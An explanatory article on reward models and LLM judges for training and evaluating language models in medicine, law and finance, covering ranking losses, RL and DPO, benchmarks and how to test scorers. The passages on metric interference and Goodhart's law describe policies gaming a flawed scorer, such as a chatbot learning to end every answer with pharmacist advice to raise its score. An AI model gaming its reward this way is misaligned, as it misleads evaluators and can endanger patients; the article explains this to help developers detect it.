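# Reward models for fine-tuning and evaluating language models in professional fields

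## What a reward model is and the two jobs it does

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which developers use as a stand-in for the answer's quality. Developers use reward models mainly for fine-tuning, in which they change the behavior of a language model that already writes fluent text. Nobody can write a formula for a good medical answer or a good contract summary, so developers build a second model to estimate quality. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe reward models as proxies for what the designer wants. Most of the difficulties with reward models come from differences between the proxy and that goal.

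Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a hospital's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A tells her to avoid ibuprofen, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests asking her pharmacist about paracetamol. Answer B tells her that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and that she should take it with food. Any physician would pick A, and a decent reward model might score A at 2.0 and B at 0.5.

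The hospital's developers can use those numbers for two jobs. The first is fine-tuning the chatbot. The chatbot writes many answers to many questions, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers like A more likely and low-scoring ones like B less likely. The second is checking whether the fine-tuning worked. The developers collect answers from the old and new chatbots to a few hundred questions kept out of training, then score both sets with the same reward model. If the new chatbot's average score is higher, they conclude that it has improved.

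### The scorers and what they learn from

The language model that the developers are fine-tuning is called the policy. The two answers about ibuprofen, together with the physician's label that A is better, form a preference pair. Developers like to collect pairs because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better.

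A scalar reward model learns from such pairs. It is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number instead of text. A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers by writing a verdict, and it often needs only instructions, not special training. These may include a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each met or not met. A rubric for the warfarin question might give five points for warning about bleeding, three for naming a safer painkiller and two for asking about the dose of warfarin. Answer A would then score eight out of ten and answer B zero.

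The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is rarely achievable because people disagree about which answer is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data and 69.6% on those of other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

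Accuracy also depends heavily on how much the two answers differ in quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on training a family of chat models, reports that Meta's reward model for helpfulness was right 80.7% of the time on pairs in which annotators had marked one answer as significantly better. When the difference was negligible, its accuracy fell to 54.7%, barely above guessing. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without some idea of how hard the pairs were and who labelled them.

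### The ranking loss

To train a scalar reward model, developers need a rule that turns "A is better than B" into an adjustment of the model's weights. Nearly everyone uses the same one. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, which assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

probability that A wins = σ(score of A − score of B)

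Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the gap would be −1.5 and the loss 1.70, more than eight times as large.

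| Gap (better minus worse) | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Each pair's effect on the gap between its two scores equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong ordering. A pair that the model has backwards, with a probability of 0.82 on the wrong ordering, therefore has about four and a half times the effect of the same pair ordered correctly, where that probability is 0.18. Pairs that the model already separates widely and correctly have almost no effect.

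The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both, which gives A 102 and B 100.5, leaves the loss at 0.20. Zhao proves that adding any constant to every answer's score, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So an answer that scores 2.0 on the warfarin question isn't necessarily better medicine than one that scores 1.4 on a question about a rash. The zero point is also arbitrary, and developers set it by hand. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

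This matters for the second job. If the old and new chatbots answer the same questions, the unknown constant for each question cancels when the developers subtract one average from the other. If the two chatbots answer different questions, it doesn't, and the comparison may be worthless. In practice raw scores can carry more information than the loss guarantees: when Meta had annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, the reward models in *Llama 2* lined up well with the ratings. (A rubric score has no such problem with its zero point, since eight points out of ten means the same thing however other answers did.)

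A label also leaves out the reason for the choice. Zhao gives a medical example in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records the preference, but not how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers. The reward model has to infer these things from many pairs, and it extrapolates to cases the pairs don't cover.

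### How the score changes the policy

Reinforcement learning is the most direct use of the score. The policy writes an answer, the reward model gives the whole answer one score, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, unlike a game, where each move changes the position for the next move.

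Developers nearly always subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it trained on. For each answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability of writing it and the starting model's. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, A scores 1.5 points higher than B, and the starting model writes each half the time. The policy with the highest average score after the penalty then writes A 95% of the time with β = 0.5, 82% with β = 1, and 57% with β = 5.

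Best-of-n is simpler. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the top one. The policy doesn't have to change, so a developer can use this method on a finished chatbot, though it requires generating n times as many answers. The winning answers can also become training examples. In the early rounds of fine-tuning *Llama 2*, Meta sampled several answers per prompt, kept the best by reward score and trained the model to imitate them. It added reinforcement learning to this process only in the last round.

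Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. The toy calculation above went from scores to the best policy, and DPO works back from a policy to the scores that would make it the best. The score of an answer is β times that same log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ranking loss uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so the extra term cancels. DPO therefore puts the policy's log ratios into the ranking loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. A reward model or a judge may still have been used beforehand to label the better answer in each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes DPO as far simpler than reinforcement learning, but adds that reinforcement learning has continued to win out.

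### Two meanings of "critic"

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, a study of reward models for particular domains, that a good specialised reward model can help domain-specific fine-tuning "as a learning critic or an evaluation metric". Acting as a learning critic is the first job, in which the reward model scores answers so that the policy can learn from them, and serving as an evaluation metric is the second. The researchers wanted specialised reward models because they thought general language models could not handle every field, especially those that require professional knowledge. General models have improved enormously since 2023, so that reason needs to be tested again.

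The word "critic" is confusing here because reinforcement learning already uses it for the value function, a model that predicts how much reward to expect before the answer is complete. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model is the actor, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the value function is the critic. The critic makes training steadier. Suppose it predicts 1.2 for the warfarin question. Answer A scores 2.0, which is 0.8 above the prediction, so the algorithm makes it more likely. Answer B scores 0.5, which is 0.7 below, so the algorithm makes it less likely. Without a prediction to compare against, both scores are positive and the training signal is much noisier.

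The reward model and the value function are easy to confuse, in code as well as in prose. Stiennon and colleagues started their value function with the same size and weights as the reward model, then updated it during training while keeping the reward model fixed. But only the reward model defines what counts as good. An error in the value function makes training slower or less stable, while an error in the reward model can lead training smoothly towards the wrong behaviour.

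### From word overlap to human preferences

The practice of using one score to both train and evaluate a system is older than the term "reward model" in language work. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it to machine translation and summarisation in the 2010s. Researchers graded systems with BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that count how many words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference, but trained them to predict the next word. Reinforcement learning let researchers train systems directly on the metric by using it as the reward.

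This worked badly. Systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well because it was full of the right words. Researchers patched the problem by mixing the old training objective back in or by adding hand-made rewards. Learned metrics, which are neural networks that compare meaning instead of counting shared words, later reduced the problem considerably, by Gehrmann's account. One of them, BLEURT, followed what was becoming a standard path. Its developers published it as a metric in 2020, a shared competition tested it against human ratings, and other researchers tried it as a reward the year after.

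Reward models trained on human preferences came from work on games and robots in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues popularized the approach for text. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them with the ranking loss, and used it to fine-tune a policy. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

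The same experiments showed that a metric can become less useful as the summaries it scores improve. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the improved policy. On those summaries, the reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

### One score for both jobs

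Developers reuse the score because physicians and lawyers are expensive and slow, while a reward model can grade ten thousand answers overnight. Meta reports in *Llama 2* that, to save money and time, it used its latest reward models' scores when choosing among candidate versions and brought in human raters only for major versions.

When the same reward model is used for fine-tuning and evaluation, any mistake in it affects both. Suppose the hospital's reward model adds half a point whenever an answer ends with advice to consult a pharmacist. Fine-tuning will lead the chatbot to end every answer that way, including answers to patients who need an ambulance, and the average score will rise by nearly half a point. When the developers then grade the new chatbot with the same reward model, the flaw will appear as an improvement.

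Meta knew about this risk, and *Llama 2* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Meta checked its scores against a second, more general reward model and found that the two did not diverge. It also had GPT-4 compare its model's answers with ChatGPT's. The model's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons.

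*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect more closely in translation. It uses the term metric interference for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. One experiment used COMET, a learned metric, to choose among 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, a gain that would normally indicate a clear improvement to human readers, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Most of the other learned metrics also rose, but this is weak evidence of improvement because their designs and training data are similar to COMET's, so they may share its mistakes. Selecting with a judge model did not avoid the problem. When Prometheus 2, an open judge model, chose among Chinese-to-English translations, its own score went up and COMET's went down.

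The obvious precaution is to avoid using the same model for both jobs. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one learned metric only to select translations and five other metrics to evaluate them. Two of the five, BLEU and ChrF++, count overlap with a reference translation, so they have no training data in common with the selection metric. The study also used human raters, but for only one of its seven language pairs.

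## Testing whether a general-purpose reward model is good enough

Before the hospital's developers pay physicians for any labels, they should test whether an existing general-purpose model is good enough. They could download an open scalar reward model trained on everyday chat, or prompt a strong general language model to act as a judge. Both options take little effort to try. A specialised reward model takes a lot of expert time, so it is worth building only if it is clearly better.

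### Why a general scorer might fail

A general-purpose reward model may lack knowledge of the field. Naproxen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin just as ibuprofen does, and a reward model that lacks this fact can't mark down an answer for recommending naproxen to a patient on warfarin. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that the problem grows during fine-tuning, as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training examples, and that even small changes in wording can change the score a lot.

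A general-purpose reward model may also fall short because public preference data comes largely from chat users and hired labellers, who can tell whether an answer reads well more easily than whether its dose is right. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that in dietetics and mental health, an LLM judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time, but with dietitians only 64% of the time and with mental health experts 60%. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and mental health experts 72%, so disagreement among experts explains only part of the gap. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field. These results are for 2024 models, and newer judges may do better.

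Scorers may also reward fluency. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An LLM judge's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners, and the professional tone of the answers hid serious legal errors.

Expert labels don't fully solve this. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between pairs of answers. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinician's choice slightly better (0.588) than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.551), on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing.

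That evidence is weaker than it seems. Completeness is part of good medicine, and the two groups of features overlap heavily, since all the features together reach only 0.731. The clinicians chose the answer they rated more harmful in only 4% of comparisons. In another 42%, they rated the two answers equally harmless, so something other than harm decided their choice. A reward model trained on those tied pairs learns about presentation but not about harm.

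Finally, most scorers can't look anything up. A scalar reward model usually has to score a cited guideline by how plausible it looks, without checking that it exists. Even with the source documents in the prompt, general reward models have been poor at checking citations. In *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which covers systems that answer from retrieved documents, one of the best reward models was right 80.9% of the time on general helpfulness but only 67.9% on citation quality. This may be the easiest weakness to fix, because a judge can use tools. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gave its judge one tool for querying the US regulator's database of company filings and another for reading spreadsheets.

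### A test on Chinese law

The most direct test of general scorers in a professional field comes from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*. They built 1,331 preference pairs from Chinese legal tasks and ran 38 models on them. (Franzone and colleagues gave the same name to a different benchmark, which only language models labelled.) The tasks fall into five levels:

- knowledge, such as reciting a statute
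- understanding, such as extracting a timeline from a case file
- analysis, such as identifying the issues in dispute
- decision, such as predicting a prison sentence
- writing, such as drafting an indictment

Every question came with a reference answer, one accepted as correct, which legal annotators used to write a rubric. About 30 language models of very different sizes then wrote candidate answers. The researchers used simple rules to score the answers that a formula could check. For instance, a predicted prison sentence lost one point out of 100 for every month it was off. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest against the rubrics. The researchers then chose pairs in which the better answer scored at least 10% higher and ranked in the top half, and five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking the pairs.

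Judges saw each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers averaged the two results. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | general judge | 86.9 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | general judge | 83.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
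| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | fine-tuned judge | 78.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 78.1 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | general judge | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| LegalOne-8B | legal model as judge | 74.7 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 70.9 | 68.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 63.7 |

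Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most robust legal reward models. This holds for the models they tested, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of model size. None of the fine-tuned reward models had more than 8 billion parameters, and they were compared with some of the largest models in the world. Among models of the same size, fine-tuning on general preferences helped. Skywork's scalar model built on Qwen3-8B beat the plain Qwen3-8B by 2.4 points, and its version built on Llama 3.1 8B beat the plain Llama model by 3.5. A developer who can afford a frontier model as judge should probably use one, but the choice is less clear for someone who has to score millions of answers on a few graphics cards.

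LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal work, scored 83.5% on the knowledge pairs, well above the other small models in the table. But it scored 54.8% on the writing pairs, hardly better than guessing, so legal knowledge alone doesn't make a model good at telling a sound indictment from a poor one.

All of these accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic preference. If Gemini preferred a polished answer with a fatal legal mistake and the student caught it, the pair was dropped from the benchmark, even though another judge might make the same error. For the writing tasks, the students also saw the automatic scorer's reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them. Both choices could favour judges over scalar reward models.

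Judges' bias towards their own work seems to be a smaller problem here. When a judge had written one of the two answers, it picked its own answer less often than that answer was labelled as better.

### What helped the legal judges

Judges did much better when shown the reference answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 80.5% to 88.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8%. Qwen3-14B, which is small enough for a hospital or law firm to run on its own machines, rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost matching the 86.9% that Claude Opus 4.7 reached without a reference.

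Some of this gain is close to automatic. Nearly half of the decision pairs (137 of 296) ask for a prison sentence, and their labels depend on how far each answer is from the reference sentence, so a judge given the reference only needs to subtract. With the reference, GPT-5.2's accuracy on decision tasks rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. The reference helped less on writing tasks, where many different drafts could be good. Two of the five judges got worse on these tasks, though with only 124 writing pairs, a change of a few points means little.

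Asking the judge to write its own rubric first didn't reliably help. Four of the five judges' scores changed by little more than a point in either direction, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that model-written rubrics tend to be generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness, while the human-written ones named the specific legal points. Letting the models reason at length before the verdict made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.7 points and Qwen3-8B lost 0.9.

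### Training on legal pairs

If general preferences transfer poorly to law, training on legal preferences should work better. Huang and colleagues tested this with about 39,000 training pairs, 33,000 from judicial exam questions and 6,000 from an existing legal dataset. For each question they sampled six answers from two models, had GPT-5.2 score them against the reference answer, and paired the best with the worst. They trained scalar reward models with the ranking loss and judges with reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct verdict. They started from two models, Qwen3-8B and the older, weaker Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are overall accuracy in percent on the 1,331 test pairs.

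| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no training | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Judge, no training, shown the reference answer | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Trained judge, 6,000 pairs | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Trained judge, 39,000 pairs | 79.0 | 70.8 |

Training gave disappointing results for Qwen3-8B. The scalar version scored 2.7 points below the untrained judge, and the trained judge gained 3.3 points, about half the gain from giving the untrained judge the reference answer. The same training pairs helped Qwen2.5-7B more. Its scalar version gained around seven points and beat the untrained judge with the reference answer.

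After training on all 39,000 pairs, both scalar models scored about 73%, although the untrained judges had started ten points apart. That may be the most a model of this size can reach with these pairs, so training on them improves a weak judge but makes a stronger one worse. If so, better pairs might still produce a better legal reward model. The experiment shows that 39,000 pairs labelled by GPT-5.2 weren't enough for Qwen3-8B, but not how well the same number labelled by practising lawyers would work.

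Huang and colleagues also tested whether reward models that are more accurate on their pairs are better at choosing among answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 50 questions from each of two other Chinese legal benchmarks, LawBench and LexEval, and ten reward models each selected the best answers. The average score was 51.0 without selection, 54.3 with Claude Opus 4.5, 52.4 with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and 50.9 with the weakest reward model. The ten models ranked almost the same as they had on the legal pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

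Scores differ by only 3.4 points from best to worst on 100 questions, and a different 100 questions could easily reorder those that are close together. The general pattern is unlikely to be noise, though. For a developer, it matters more that even the best judge added little, since a strong judge can't pick a good answer out of four if the policy didn't write one.

### Medicine and finance

The closest counterpart in medicine, *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is older, and its results are much less encouraging. It contains 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two answers sampled from a pool of 12 models. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions, including accuracy and relevance. Of the 32 models tested as judges, OpenAI's o1 did best, agreeing with the doctors 68.9% of the time. The medical models scored between 51% and 58%, below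 many general models of similar size.

Those numbers are a poor guide to what a general judge can do now. All 32 models are old, and judging from images is a different skill from judging text. The researchers also drew the two answers at random, so some pairs may have differed little in quality. The scores for individual organs are even less reliable, because each organ has about 80 questions, which gives a score near 60% a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

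Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 questions, which raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 57.5% with one method and 54.9% with another. They call the improvement substantial, but a judge that is right 57.5% of the time is still too unreliable to use. No doctor labelled the training data. The researchers treated answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as good and, for the second method, answers from a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family as bad. Like the legal experiment, this one therefore tests specialised data without expert labels.

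In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model for finance on 3,000 worked solutions to Chinese finance questions. The reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, because a small mistake partway through a financial calculation can ruin the result. They used it to choose which worked solutions a 7-billion-parameter model should train on, then tested that model on further questions from the same collection.

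| How they chose the training solutions | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.3 |
| At random | 43.8 |
| General maths process reward model, 7B | 56.5 |
| General maths process reward model, 72B | 57.1 |
| Fin-PRM, 8B | 58.2 |

Fin-PRM, the specialised scorer, did best, at 14.4 points above random choice, but a maths scorer with no financial training was 13.3 points above. That is perhaps unsurprising, since much of financial reasoning is arithmetic and logic. The test also favoured Fin-PRM, because its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions. The best argument for using Fin-PRM may be its size, since it did slightly better than a general model nine times as large.

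General judges have also done respectably on open-ended financial work when given guidance from experts. In *ICBCBench* (2026), judges using expert-written rubrics agreed with finance experts on 72.9% of pairwise comparisons, about as often as the experts agreed with one another, though on only 15 samples. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) had three finance professionals re-mark 10% of its open-ended items and found an average agreement of 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 across tasks.

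The concern that general-purpose reward models lack specialist knowledge sounds the most serious, but the evidence supports it least. In each of these fields, scorers without field-specific training matched or came close to the specialised ones, and in law the largest general scorers were well ahead. General scorers often lacked the right answer to compare against, or a list of what mattered in the case, and a developer can supply both in the prompt.

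### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

A developer choosing a reward model will probably start with a leaderboard. The original RewardBench (2024) is no longer much help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that the best models score above 95% on it, and some of its labels came from GPT-4, which favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences. More seriously, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

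In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench from 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The team first checked whether scores on the benchmark predict how well a reward model selects answers on other tests. A small model, Tulu 3 8B, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of maths, coding, factual recall and similar skills, and 113 reward models each picked the answer it rated highest. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with how well the picked answers did.

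In reinforcement learning, by contrast, extra reward model accuracy made almost no difference above a fairly low threshold. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the model to about the same level as DPO.

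Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had started from a different model than the policy had, and even a small difference could cause this problem. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model, yet a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3 8B. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts differed from those in the reinforcement learning run. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's training recipe on their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They trained only scalar reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so the same problem may not affect a large general judge.

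The legal results give another reason to distrust a general ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came top of *RewardBench 2* with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5% and the Skywork version built on Qwen3-8B with 78.4%. On the Chinese legal pairs of Huang and colleagues, it came last of the three with 70.9%, against 81.1% for Gemini and 78.1% for the Qwen version. Language probably explains much of this, as Qwen models are strong in Chinese. A Chinese law firm that chose between the two Skywork models by their *RewardBench 2* scores would have picked the one that scored lower on the legal pairs.

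### Running a local test

Instead of trusting a leaderboard, an organization can test candidate scorers on its own work. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) recommends this, after finding across 20 datasets that LLM judges' agreement with people varied widely with the task and the raters' expertise. The test is small enough for a hospital to run in a few weeks.

To test a general-purpose reward model, the developers should first sample questions from the chatbot's logs, with patients' details removed. The sample should roughly match how often each kind of question occurs, but with extra questions of the rare but dangerous kinds. The developers should keep all these questions out of later training. The answers should come mostly from the policy they plan to fine-tune, because the reward model will have to rank that policy's answers.

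The two answers in each pair should be close in quality, because any reward model can tell a sensible answer from gibberish. *PRMB* (2026), a reward-model benchmark for counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy, discarded obviously poor answers and kept pairs with moderate differences in quality. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and agreed with the labels 86% to 94% of the time, so a pair can be close without being ambiguous.

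Developers can also create close pairs by editing a good answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a benchmark, RM-Bench, whose pairs may differ by only a few words that introduce a factual error, with the style held constant. For the warfarin question, the developers could replace "paracetamol" with "naproxen" in answer A, which would make the answer dangerous but leave it just as fluent and cautious in tone. They could also pair a short correct answer with a long, polished one that contains a mistake, to test directly for the bias towards presentation.

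Physicians then label the pairs without being told which model wrote each answer, and the judge isn't told either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied whether medical judges favour their own answers. Its main experiment removed the models' names and shuffled the answers separately for each judge and question.

Each pair needs to be judged in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Averaging the two results, as Huang and colleagues did, hides how often this happens, because a judge that always picks the first answer averages 50%, the same as one that picks at random. *J1* (2025) uses a stricter measure on some of its tests, position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. By that measure, a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero and one that picks at random averages 25%. Order doesn't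 affect scalar reward models, because they score each answer separately.

Testing several set-ups at once makes sense because the labels cost far more than the model calls. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with eight finance experts before choosing GPT-5 as its judge. Each expert had needed tens of hours to grade a single report. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, tried twelve judge set-ups on only 50 expert-labelled answers. The hospital should at least test its preferred judge with and without a reference answer. It should also record the exact model version, prompt and settings, because a provider's update can change how a judge behaves. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends keeping this record for financial applications.

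How many pairs are enough depends on the margin of error. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 80% accuracy on 200 pairs, p × (1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 200 gives 0.0008, whose square root is about 0.028, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.055. So the scorer's true accuracy on this kind of pair could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%.

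| Pairs | Margin at 80% accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±12.4 |
| 100 | ±7.8 |
| 200 | ±5.5 |
| 500 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |

This holds only if the pairs are independent. Ten pairs made from the same question carry less information than ten pairs from ten questions, so the true margin is wider when pairs share a question.

The developers should also break results down by task, although this leaves a smaller sample for each estimate. GPT-5.5's overall result on the legal pairs looked acceptable, but it scored 20 points lower on decision tasks than on knowledge tasks. In the clinicians' ratings that Elhassan and colleagues collected, 38.2% of the models' answers in pathology were inaccurate or harmful, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology, so a scorer's mistakes would matter much more in pathology. If the hospital splits 200 pairs evenly over five kinds of question, each kind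 gets 40 pairs and a margin of error of about 12 points. That is enough to detect a very poor scorer but not to rank two decent ones. The developers should collect more pairs for questions where a mistake could kill someone.

Comparing two scorers takes fewer pairs than the table suggests if both score the same pairs. Only the pairs that exactly one scorer gets right help show which is better. For example, if only the first scorer is right on 24 of 200 pairs and only the second is right on 10, the first is seven percentage points more accurate. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about one time in forty.

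A scorer that does well on the pairs is still worth testing on the actual task. The easiest test is best-of-n, in which the policy writes, say, eight answers to each of 100 new questions and the scorer picks one answer per question. Physicians then compare each pick with an answer chosen at random from the same eight. If they can't see an improvement, either the scorer is choosing badly or the policy's answers are all very similar. Reading a few dozen sets of answers will usually show which.

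## Turning expert judgment into data

The local test needs a few hundred labels from physicians, and training a specialised reward model takes thousands. Before hiring anyone, the hospital's developers have to decide what the physicians should produce. A physician can pick the better of two answers (a preference pair), write the correct answer herself (a reference answer), or list what a good answer must contain (a rubric). These three kinds of data differ enormously in price.

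### Three ways to spend an expert's hour

Preference pairs, in which an expert picks the better of two answers, are the cheapest form of expert judgment to collect. A physician's choice can reflect things she would struggle to put into words, such as a tone that would frighten a patient, but the label covers only those two answers and doesn't include her reason. Once the model being trained writes better answers than either, the developers need new pairs.

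Writing a reference answer takes about as long as doing the work itself, minutes for the warfarin question and perhaps days for a merger memo. A judge can then compare any number of later answers with it. This works best where only one answer is right, as with the prison sentences in the Chinese legal pairs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench* that experts would dispute the reference in much of commercial law. Court results are a poor substitute because a strong brief can lose when the facts favor the other side.

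It also matters who writes the reference answers. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark whose developers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of the benchmark's four scales.

A rubric takes the most expert time. For *ProfBench*, each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, though that included writing the question and grading three answers. A rubric records the reasons for a score, so another physician can check them, and a judge can apply it to every later answer to the same question. It leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. An answer that warns the patient about bleeding, names paracetamol and asks about her dose would get full marks on the warfarin rubric, even if it also frightened her into stopping her warfarin.

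### Comparing the methods with the same lawyers

Yang and colleagues compared pairwise judgments with rubrics. They recruited 51 practising lawyers and gave them 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnity clause. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers and was instructed to make them excellent, good or intermediate, so the researchers knew the intended order.

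Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to score one answer against a ready-made rubric. Their comparisons favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The difference looks far larger when the judgments of about 17 lawyers per match-up are pooled. The rank correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

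Much of the lawyers' advantage over guessing may come from length, since the answers intended to be better were also longer. The researchers repeated 300 comparisons after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. That would leave the comparisons only about six points better than guessing. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because careful legal work often takes more words.

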